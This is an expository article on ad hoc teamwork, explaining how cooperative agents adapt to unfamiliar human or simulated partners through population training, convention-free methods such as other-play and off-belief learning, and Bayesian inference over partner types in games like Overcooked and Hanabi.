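# Ad hoc teamwork and online adaptation to unfamiliar human partners

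## What is ad hoc teamwork, and why is a new partner hard?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners without prior agreement or joint training. The agent is a robot or a computer program, and the partner may be another program or a person. Researchers have studied the problem since the mid-2000s, first in robot soccer and later in grid worlds, cooking games and card games. Designers can give the agent a single description of how people behave, fixed before deployment, or they can build it to learn what a particular partner is like during the interaction and adjust its behaviour accordingly. The second approach is called online adaptation.

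### A game with two conventions

Two players each choose left or right at the same time, without talking. The team earns 10 points if their choices match and nothing if they differ. The game has two conventions, "both go left" and "both go right". They are equally good, but each works only if both players follow it.

Suppose two designers each train a pair of players, and the first pair happens to settle on left and the second on right. Each pair earns 10 points a round. If one player from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they earn nothing every round, although each would score perfectly with its old partner.

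The ego agent is the one agent the designer controls, and its teammates are its partners. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "always go left". The return is the total reward the team earns over an episode, one complete run of the task. The best response to a given partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. In this game, the best response to a partner who always goes left is to go left. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself, while cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Here self-play earns 10 a round, and cross-play averages 5 if training settles on each side half the time.

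No fixed policy does better than that average, where a fixed policy is one that does not adapt to what the partner's earlier actions reveal about that partner. An ego agent that goes left with probability *p* earns 10*p* a round with a left-player and 10(1 − *p*) with a right-player, so if the two kinds are equally common, it averages 5 whatever *p* is. Over ten rounds with the same partner, an ego agent that guesses once and then copies the partner's previous move earns an average of 5 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 95, compared with 50 for a fixed policy. This assumes that the partner chooses the same side every round. Two copiers that start on opposite sides will swap sides every round and never match.

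### The general problem

Most tasks run for many steps, and each player sees only part of what is going on. Researchers usually describe them as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Written out for a single partner, the objective given in *JaxAHT* (2026), the paper behind a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, is

$$J_{\text{AHT}}(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim \mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a^e_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

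Here $\pi_e$ is the ego agent's policy and $\pi_p$ is the partner's, which is drawn from $\mathcal{P}_{\text{eval}}$, a distribution over partners absent from training. At step $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the two players take actions $a^e_t$ and $a^p_t$, and both receive the same reward $r$. The episode lasts $T$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The inner expectation averages over randomness in the environment and the two policies, and the outer expectation averages over partners.

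Neither player necessarily sees $s_t$. Each gets its own partial observation and chooses an action based on its history, the record of what it has observed and done so far. Any evidence about who the partner is must come from that history. The designer can choose only $\pi_e$.

A low return may come from a poor ego agent or a weak partner, so *JaxAHT* divides the team's return by the return a best response would earn with the same partner. Computing the best response exactly is feasible only in simple cases, so the library estimates it by training an agent with that partner alone. Agents trained with a varied set of partners sometimes beat this estimated upper bound, which shows that some of the estimates were too low.

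### The 2010 challenge

The forerunner of the field is Bowling and McCracken's (2005) study of robot soccer, *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*. They considered teams of independent agents that don't know one another, each with its own skills and ways of coordinating. They proposed two techniques, one adaptive and one predictive, for a single agent joining such a team.

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) then named the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* and posed the challenge of creating an autonomous agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers without a common language rush to help and nobody knows who has a phone, who can run fast or who is trained in first aid. Besides lacking shared conventions,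 a newcomer must therefore judge what the others can do, what they know and how they will react to its actions.

The challenge came with a procedure for deciding which of two candidate agents is the better ad hoc partner. It needs a domain from which to sample tasks, a pool of possible partners, a score for each team on each task, and a minimum acceptable score. Every agent in the pool has to be competent, in the sense that it belongs to at least one team from the pool whose expected score reaches the minimum on every task. The evaluator then repeats these steps:

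1. Sample a task.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents from the pool whose expected score on that task reaches the minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place and add the team's score to its total. Then do the same with the second candidate, on the same task and with the same remaining members.

The candidate with the higher total wins. Both candidates know the domain and the pool in advance, but not which members they will join.

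In ten rounds of the left-right game, with a pool split evenly between left-players and right-players and a minimum of 80 points, only matched pairs qualify. The candidate replaces one player in a pair, so its partner is equally likely to be a left-player or a right-player. The copier averages 95 and "always left" averages 50, so the copier wins. If the pool contained only left-players, "always left" would earn 100 and beat the copier. The result holds only for the domain and pool used, as in every experiment that tests an ego agent on simulated partners.

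*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem. First, the team cannot assign roles or train together beforehand, though the ego agent may already know something about its partners, for example from an expert who has worked with them. Second, the ego agent does not control its partners. It can influence what they do, but it cannot directly change their policies or, since partners may learn, the way they learn. Third, the team shares a goal. Stone and colleagues had assumed perfectly aligned interests, but Mirsky and colleagues also allow partners to have private aims, such as a striker's bonus for scoring, provided these do not conflict with the common task.

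A shared goal removes a protection that competitive games provide. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent planning for a perfect opponent can only gain when the opponent blunders, whereas a partner's blunder in a cooperative game hurts both players. In their small example, an agent tries for a reward of 8 because it expects its partner to choose well, but the partner errs and the team gets 1, the worst possible outcome.

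### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating well from the first encounter with a partner that someone else trained independently. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which training method several designers should agree on if they will build their agents separately and cannot agree on strategies.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever, except that one lever pays only 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine better levers. Nothing distinguishes these nine from one another, so two players choosing among them at random earn 0.11 on average. Their proposed method, other-play, trains an agent with copies of itself for which the interchangeable levers are randomly relabelled. The agent learns to pull the 0.9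 lever, the only one that two strangers can both single out, and so earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

That solution depends on the partner having had the same training. If the partner always pulls some other lever, the other-play agent earns nothing in every round, whereas an agent that observes its partner can match it from the second round. The left-right game has no odd lever to single out, so other-play averages 5, like every other method that does not adapt.

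Researchers distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination in different ways. For Hu and colleagues, ad hoc teamwork typically involves learning what the others are like during the interaction, while pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to update a policy built in training. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, distinguish them by the partner's origin. In zero-shot coordination the partner comes from the same training algorithm, while in ad hoc play it may come from a different one. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. A human partner fits ad hoc teamwork better under either of the first two definitions, because people usually stay long enough to be observed and are not produced by a training algorithm.

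### Four test tasks

Most experiments use one of four games.

In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food, and every agent and item of food has a level. Agents can collect an item if the levels of those loading it add up to at least the item's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). When an item's level is too high for one agent, several must be at that item at the same time, so the order in which they visit the food becomes a convention.

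In Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, two cooks share a small kitchen and can both see all of it. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five original layouts range from a cramped room, where the cooks bump into each other, to kitchens where neither can finish a soup alone.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) restricts each cook's view and adds several recipes. The current recipe may be displayed where only one cook can see it. In some layouts, no fixed policy can coordinate with a stranger, so the cooks have to establish a signalling code during play, and their only feedback is whether a delivery succeeds.

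Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and build five coloured stacks in ascending order, for at most 25 points. They learn about their own hands from a limited supply of hints, so they rely heavily on conventions about what each hint means. For ad hoc play, *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommends showing the ego agent ten games its future partners played among themselves, then having it join them for one game.

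Cross-play in these games can fail because agents lack practice in unfamiliar situations, a problem that has little to do with conventions. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in Counter Circuit, one of the original Overcooked layouts. The agents averaged 163 points with themselves and 59 with one another. The researchers then repeated the training, still by self-play alone, but started episodes from situations that mismatched pairs had produced. Cross-play rose to 140. No two agents had trained together, so the gain came from practice in unfamiliar situations and not from agreed conventions. A more robust fixed policy therefore addresses part of the problem, but a gap of 44 points between self-play and cross-play remained in Counter Circuit, and one of 71 in another layout, Coordination Ring.

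The same remedy helped much less in the OvercookedV2 layouts that require a new code, which pose the same problem as the left-right game. In the simpler layout, self-play agents scored 145 with themselves and −81 with each other (wrong deliveries lose points), and the wider range of starting situations raised the second score only to −55.

### Frozen weights and fixed behaviour

Designers usually freeze a neural network's weights, the numbers set during training, before deployment. The agent can still adapt if its policy takes the whole history as input, because the same weights can then produce different actions after different histories. The copier in the left-right game, for example, adapts to its partner while following a rule that never changes.

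A recurrent network tracks the history of an interaction in an internal memory $h_t$, which it updates at every step from the previous memory and the new observation, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. Training fixes the function $f$, but $h_t$ keeps changing in response to what the partner does. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can instead take the record of past interactions as input, which makes in-context adaptation possible. A network with no memory can still step aside when the partner blocks its way, but it cannot use what the partner did earlier.

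In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent ego agent in Overcooked with partners that were fast at one subtask and slow at another. They gave the ego agent an extra action that set the partner's current subtask. After training, they swapped the partner halfway through a 600-step episode for one with the opposite strengths. The rate of soup deliveries recovered after the swap, and the ego agent moved the new partner to the subtask it did well. In a harder version, the ego agent could not see its partner, and the partners differed in how often they acted at random. Memory and training with varied partners both helped here. The ego agent still averaged 9.43 soups an episode, compared with 5.8 for the same kind of network trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

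Published descriptions do not always distinguish partners with fixed parameters from partners with fixed behaviour. Dizdarević and colleagues built simulated Hanabi partners from more than 100,000 games between people, and note that "fixed neural parameters do not imply static behaviour", because these partners respond to the history of the game. Elsewhere, the same paper describes the partners as keeping their behaviour fixed during testing, apparently meaning that nobody retrains them.

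An agent with access to the history may still use it poorly. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) took two transformer methods that adapt in context on single-agent tasks and tested them in OvercookedV2 with partners whose policies stayed fixed. The methods often scored below a random baseline and showed no clear improvement as the interaction went on. The test was severe because the training partners came from reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules. The partners that Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped in mid-episode differed only in how fast they did two known jobs, which is probably much easier to learn from experience than an unfamiliar strategy seen through a restricted view.

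## What does an agent gain and lose when its model of people is fixed in advance?

There are three main ways to set an agent's expectations of unfamiliar people before deployment. A designer can train the agent with a model that imitates recorded players, train it with a large and varied set of simulated partners, or change the training so that the agent never picks up arbitrary conventions.

Each of these fixes the model of people in advance. Several of the agents below have recurrent networks, so they can still respond to what a partner did earlier in the episode, but they cannot revise the range of partners that training prepared them for.

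### Cloning recorded players

Carroll and colleagues brought the imitation approach to Overcooked in 2019. They trained a separate agent for each kitchen, in three steps:

1. Record pairs of people playing, and discard unfinished games and those that scored less than one person could roughly earn alone.
2. Split the recordings into two halves and train a network on each half to predict a player's next action from 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion. This is behaviour cloning. One clone becomes the training partner, and the other stands in for people at test time.
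3. Treat the first clone as part of the kitchen and train the ego agent with it by reinforcement learning.

If $J(\pi,\pi_p)$ is the expected return of an ego agent with policy $\pi$ and a partner with policy $\pi_p$, the third step looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,\hat{\pi}_H)$$

where $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the clone. In most kitchens, agents that trained with the clone from the start never learned to cook well, because the clone earned the points without them. The researchers therefore began with self-play and shifted gradually to the clone.

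The agent learns an approximate best response to one simulated person, a clone that stands in for everybody. The clone has no memory, so it neither learns nor adjusts to the agent. It also copies people imperfectly. Some clones walked into each other indefinitely until the researchers added a rule that a player stuck in one place for three steps acts at random.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens, for 400 timesteps each, with one of three agents: the clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, or an agent from a population of three that had trained with one another. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its overall lead over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01) was statistically significant.

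That result excludes 41 games, including many in which the person ignored the task and mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, the lead over self-play is not quite significant (p = .06). The exclusions matter because people using an unfamiliar machine may well want to test it, and a model cloned from two people cooking together doesn't include that behavior.

### How much human data there is

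After the discards, the 2019 dataset held 76 joint games, with 12 to 17 per kitchen. Half went to the test clone, so each training clone learned from six to nine games.

Later collections are larger. *JaxAHT* comes with 1,299 games of level-based foraging played by 180 people. For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues built their stand-ins for human players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. They released only 3,079 of these games, about 2%, so entrants to their challenge still have little data to work with.

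Even the Hanabi collection is narrow in one respect, because all of its games follow the H-group conventions, a written set of strategies that players on the site use. An agent that does well with these stand-ins has shown that it can play with people who know the conventions, but this is little evidence of how it would do with a casual player who has never heard of them.

### Training with a varied population

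Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dispensed with recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, builds a partner population from self-play agents:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Keep three versions of each: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished agent.
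3. Freeze all 96 versions and train the ego agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The objective is the average return over the population:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96}J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

Different seeds lead to different conventions, and the partially trained versions represent less skilled players. The method therefore assumes that people differ in conventions and skill but all want to deliver as much soup as possible.

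Training with unfinished versions of its partners as well as finished ones more than doubled the ego agent's average deliveries per episode with a clone of human players, from 4.7 to 10.6. With completely untrained partners, the average rose from 1.0 to 8.6. Increasing the population from 4 self-play agents to 32 raised deliveries with the clone from 8.4 to 10.6, but 128 agents gave only 10.8.

The human trial had 114 participants, all living in the United States. Each played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each of five kitchens, with a changing sequence of agents. After every second episode, they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Participants earned 10 cents for each dish served, and the average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 dishes an episode across all the agents.

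Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a clone-trained agent, a self-play agent or an agent from a population that had trained together (p < .001 in each case). The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent, as it had in 2019. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all the others, although its lead over the clone-trained one was barely significant (p = .047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the population that had trained together, even though their teams delivered similar numbers of dishes with each.

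The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that material for the training clone, roughly a third of what the 2019 clones had. The trial is good evidence that a varied population beats a clone made from very little data, but it didn't test a clone made from thousands of games. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

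Fictitious Co-Play has become a standard baseline, and newer methods have beaten it with human partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these, which trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in a trial with 73 people.

### Partners who want something else

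*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) challenged the assumption that everyone has the same goal. In its Distant Tomato kitchen, cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes much more walking. Every self-play agent in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make only onion soup. An ego agent trained with them keeps adding onions when its partner is filling a pot with tomatoes, and the mixed soup is worthless.

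Their remedy is to give each simulated partner a hidden reward of its own:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top}w$$

Here $\phi$ records which events occur when the two players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ set how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random.
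2. For each set, train two agents together, one pursuing the hidden reward and the other the ordinary game reward. Keep the first as a partner.
3. Remove near-duplicates by comparing how often each kind of event occurs in the partners' games.
4. Fill the other half of the population with ordinary reward-seeking partners, for 36 in total, and train the ego agent with all of them on the game reward.

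Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that does not adapt, some hidden reward exists under which that policy is an equilibrium choice. This condition holds trivially, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good. The proof therefore does not guarantee that randomly drawn weights will produce partners who resemble real people. That depends on the list of events, which the designer writes by hand.

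The experiments are more persuasive. In Distant Tomato, the new agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6. With clones of human players, the two agents scored almost the same. In Coordination Ring, one of the onion-only kitchens, the new agent scored about 160 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent about 161.

Yu and colleagues also ran a trial with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In a free-play stage, the volunteers ranked the hidden-reward agent as the most helpful. Yu and colleagues then asked them to score as highly as they could. In Distant Tomato, with people who preferred onions, the hidden-reward agent and the Fictitious Co-Play agent did about equally well (340.3 and 343.65). But when a pot already had tomatoes in it, the hidden-reward agent correctly added another tomato 1.41 times a game on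 average, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent never did. In Many Orders, a second kitchen with both ingredients, the hidden-reward agent scored 382.52 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 316.81.

An agent can perform very well on average and still be nearly useless to some of the people it meets. In Distant Tomato, this happened because the population contained no partners who cooked tomatoes. Later researchers have tried to close such gaps by building populations that cover every possible best response.

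A minority can lose out even when the population includes it. Suppose that 90% of partners in the left-right game are left-players. A fixed policy that goes left with probability $p$ earns an average per round of

$$10\,[\,0.9p+0.1(1-p)\,]=1+8p$$

The average is highest at $p=1$. Always choosing left earns an average of 9 points a round, with 10 from each left-player and 0 from each right-player. Choosing at random would give everyone 5, but training for the average return pushes the policy away from random choice. Only a different objective, or a policy that responds to the individual partner, will help the right-players.

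### Removing arbitrary conventions

A designer can also try to stop conventions from forming in the first place. Other-play, the method that solved the lever game, does this by relabelling. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the joint policy $\pi$, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the ways of swapping the five colours. At the start of each training episode, each player gets its own random relabelling and sees and acts through it, so a private code such as "blue means discard" stops working.

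Other-play requires the designer to list the symmetries, and it assumes that a partner's arbitrary choices amount to relabellings of a strategy the agent already knows. In the 2020 tests, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each method. Ordinary self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. Other-play raised the score between different agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable.

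Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. An earlier hand-written agent had averaged around 15 points with people, so other-play made learned agents competitive with careful manual design but not clearly better.

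Some private codes still work when the colours are relabelled. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) therefore removed the agent's reasons for reading any code into its partner's actions.

Suppose a partner hints that a card is green. The grounded information is that the card is green. If the players have a convention of hinting only at playable cards, the hint also means that the card is playable, but a stranger may not share that convention. Off-belief learning trains an agent to use the grounded information alone. It starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that acts at random and computes a new policy $\pi_1$ from the values

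$$Q(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big],\qquad \pi_1(a\mid h)\propto e^{Q(a\mid h)/\lambda}$$

The player has seen history $h$ but does not know the full game so far, $\tau$, which includes the hidden cards and ends in state $s$. The belief $B_{\pi_0}$ gives the probability of each possible $\tau$, assuming everyone has played at random so far. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the expected return if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from the next step on. A small $\lambda$ makes the policy choose the best action almost every time.

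The agent interprets past hints as if a random player had chosen them, so it infers nothing from the choice of hint and learns only what the hint means under the rules of the game. It still expects its partner to play sensibly in future, so it learns that giving useful facts is worthwhile. An agent that simply learned the best response to a random player would not learn this, because it would expect its partner to waste the information.

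Separate training runs should also arrive at the same policy, which self-play does not guarantee. At the last step of the game, the values depend only on the rewards and the belief, which $\pi_0$ fixes. These values determine $\pi_1$ at the last step, which determines the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

In Hanabi, the grounded policy scored 20.92 when paired with itself, about three points below agents that rely on conventions. Repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$ recovers some of the loss. A second-level agent assumes that past hints came from a player trying to be useful, so it can draw inferences such as that a partner who avoided an attractive move knew a reason not to make it. Higher-level agents also played better with a model trained to imitate human players. The designer must still guess in advance how deeply people reason, and the agent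 applies the same guess to every partner.

### Newer sources of variety

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making parts of the task costly to them. A partner receives the modified reward

$$\tilde{R}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}\in\tilde{S}]$$

where $a_t$ is the players' joint action, $\tilde{S}$ is a small set of blocked states and $\alpha$ is the penalty for entering one. (In practice the penalty rises smoothly as the partner gets near.) A partner that must avoid its usual route finds another way to do the job, which gives the ego agent a competent but different partner to practise with. Each round of training has three steps:

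1. Draw a few states to block from those the agents have already visited.
2. Train the partner policy, which knows which states are blocked, on the modified reward.
3. Train the ego agent on the ordinary reward, half the time with copies of itself and half with such partners, without telling it what is blocked.

Blocking a state that the task requires, such as a cook picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block reduces return and gradually chooses those that reduce it most less often.

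Kang and colleagues tested this on a grid where four agents start together and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 equally valid ways to assign the goals. Their agents scored 982.0 with themselves and 957.2 with agents from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play, the best rival in cross-play, scored 987.0 with itself and 236.3 with agents from other runs. The partners came from the same training method as the ego agent, and Kang and colleagues tuned their own method's settings for each task while running the rival methods from those methods' official code. They also report good results with people in Overcooked.

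Another approach varies the task and leaves the partner alone. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a single agent by self-play across a large number of generated kitchens:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\;J_m(\pi,\pi)$$

where $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{M}$. The agent went on to cooperate with people and with other methods' agents in kitchens it had never seen. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this experiment in 2019, on the grounds that an agent facing many layouts would need more general ways of coordinating. It also fits the later finding by Gessler and colleagues that much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations. The training is expensive, though. Kang and colleagues allowed this method 3 billion steps in their comparison and their own 30 million.

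Training in varied kitchens does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a foraging game, similar to the left-right game, where two agents must both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. The agents handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own agent, which had also trained with a partner population.

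### The case for deciding in advance

An agent with a good fixed model is useful from its first move. Members of the board game club played a single game with each Hanabi agent, so no agent had earlier games with its partner to learn from, and the choice of training method alone made a difference of more than six points. In short encounters, or where the first mistake does serious harm, an agent that needs time to learn how its partner behaves may never make up its early losses.

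Developers can also test such an agent more thoroughly before release. If it has no memory, the same situation always produces the same action probabilities, whoever the partner is, so users would meet the same faults that testers find. When an agent's behaviour depends on the whole interaction, testers must also consider what each partner might lead it to do. The results still depend on how good the test partners are. When Yu and colleagues tested with clones of onion cooks, they saw almost no sign of the failure that a tomato-only partner exposed at once.

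An agent that makes no guess about the individual avoids mistakes such as taking a beginner for an expert or committing to a plan after misreading two moves. However, an error in its fixed model can affect its play with every partner. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that computed a near-optimal response to the clone. When its partner was the second clone, trained on the other half of the same recordings, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both players in that test always took their most likely action, so no random move could break the loop. The learned agent, which had trained with a less predictable version of the clone, coped much better with the same error in its model.

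Identifying the partner is not always worth the risk. In *JaxAHT*'s benchmark experiments, no algorithm was consistently the best, and agents that explicitly modelled their partners benefited mainly in tasks where partners took distinct roles.

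## How does an agent identify a partner from a list of known types?

A designer can give the agent several models of people and let it work out which one fits its partner. Each model, called a type, is a hypothesis about how a partner behaves, written as a complete policy. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each type a probability before play begins, and updates it to a posterior as it watches the partner. The list of types stays the same throughout the interaction.

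### An example with two types

Suppose the ego agent's partner in Overcooked is one of two types of cook. Type A fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3, and each fetches a plate otherwise. The ego agent considers the two types equally likely at first. It then sees its partner fetch two onions and then a plate.

The probability of that sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for type A and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for type B. These are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With equal priors, the posterior for type A is

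$$\frac{0.128}{0.128+0.063}=0.67$$

and the posterior for type B is 0.33.

Suppose the kitchen needs one more onion and one plate, and the cooks choose which to fetch at the same time. They earn nothing if both fetch the same thing. They earn 10 points if the ego agent fetches the plate and the partner fetches the onion. They earn 15 if the ego agent fetches the onion and the partner fetches the plate, because the ego agent is nearer the onions and the team finishes sooner.

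If the posterior for type A is $p$, the partner will fetch an onion with probability $0.8p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.5p$. Fetching the plate then earns the agent $10(0.3+0.5p)$ on average, and fetching the onion earns $15(0.7-0.5p)$, so the plate is better when $p$ is above 0.6. Before seeing the partner act, the agent should fetch the onion, which earns 6.75 on average against 5.5 for the plate. After the three observations, it should fetch the plate, which earns 6.35 against 5.47 for the onion. If the partner then fetched a second plate, the posterior for type A would drop to 0.37 and the onion would again be better.

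### Stochastic Bayesian games

In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), Albrecht and Ramamoorthy extended this reasoning to tasks with many steps. Their method, first published in 2013, is called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. It is named after John Harsanyi, who introduced types in the 1960s to analyse games whose players lack information about one another, and Richard Bellman, who developed the standard equation for planning ahead.

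They describe the task as a stochastic Bayesian game, which has these parts:

- a set of states, including a starting state and terminal states that end the game;
- for each player, a set of actions, a set of possible types, a payoff function, and a strategy that gives the probability of each action for each type and history;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state;
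- a type distribution $\Delta$, which gives the probability of each combination of types.

At every step, the players receive types drawn at random according to $\Delta$, and each player learns only its own. The players choose their actions, the game moves to a new state, and each player receives a payoff. Payoffs can differ between players, so the model also covers games in which their interests conflict.

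A type's strategy takes the whole history as input, so one type can describe a partner who learns, or one who stops helping after the ego agent lets them down. The type distribution is pure if each player keeps one type for the whole game, and mixed if types vary at random from step to step.

The ego agent knows the rules and sees every state and action, but it does not know the partner's possible types or $\Delta$. The designer has to supply a list of guesses.

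### From observed actions to a decision

With one partner and a shared reward, the method repeats three calculations at every step.

First, it computes the posterior for each type $\theta$ from the history $H^t$:

$$\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)=\frac{L(H^t\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}L(H^t\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')},\qquad L(H^t\mid\theta)=\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi_p(a^p_\tau\mid H^\tau,\theta)$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, and the likelihood $L$ multiplies together the probabilities that type $\theta$ gave to the actions the partner took.

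It then computes the expected return of each action $a^e$ that the ego agent could take:

$$E(s,\hat H,a^e)=\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)\sum_{a^p}\pi_p(a^p\mid\hat H,\theta)\;Q(s,\hat H,a^e,a^p)$$

$$Q(s,\hat H,a^e,a^p)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^e,a^p)\Big[r(s,a^e,a^p)+\gamma\max_{a'}E(s',\hat H',a')\Big]$$

The history $\hat H$ starts as the real history and grows as the agent imagines future steps. $\hat H'$ is one step longer than $\hat H$. The first equation averages over the types and over what each type might do. The second adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of playing well from the next state on, which is calculated using the first equation again.

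Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest expected return, breaking ties at random. The onion example lasts one step, so the agent only has to compare 6.35 with 5.47.

Because each type specifies how the partner will react, the agent can predict how its own actions will affect the partner's later behavior. It can also plan for situations it has never seen this partner face. An agent that learns statistics about the partner from scratch has to encounter a situation before it can predict what will happen there.

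The formulas use $\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)$ even at imagined future steps, so the posterior stays fixed while the agent looks ahead. The agent will learn more about its partner as play continues, but it doesn't account for this when planning, so it places no value on what an action would reveal about the partner.

The recursion does not end on its own in a long task, so programs either stop it after a set number of steps or sample possible futures. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), a later study of the method, lists the computation needed for planning and the size of the type list as unsolved problems. It also reports that automatically computed priors can often work better than priors that give every type the same probability.

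### Partners who change type

Because the likelihood above is a product, a single action to which a type assigned probability zero eliminates that type permanently. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; the analysis dates from 2014) gives an example in which the partner's type varies. One type always plays action A, another always plays B, and chance picks between them with equal probability at every step. Once the partner has played both actions, both types have a likelihood of zero, so computing the posterior requires dividing zero by zero and the agent can no longer predict the partner's actions.

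Replacing the product with a sum avoids the collapse:

$$L(H^t\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi_p(a^p_\tau\mid H^\tau,\theta)$$

In the same example, each type's sum grows whenever the partner plays its action, and the posterior settles on the correct half and half.

The sum can give the wrong posterior when the partner's type never changes. In another of their examples, the partner always plays A, and the list contains that type and one that plays A or B with equal probability. After $t$ steps the correct type has a sum of $t$ and the random type has $t/2$, so the posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3, when the correct values are 1 and 0. The agent therefore keeps expecting action B one time in six from a partner who never plays it. The product posterior converges to the correct type here because the random type's likelihood halves at every step.

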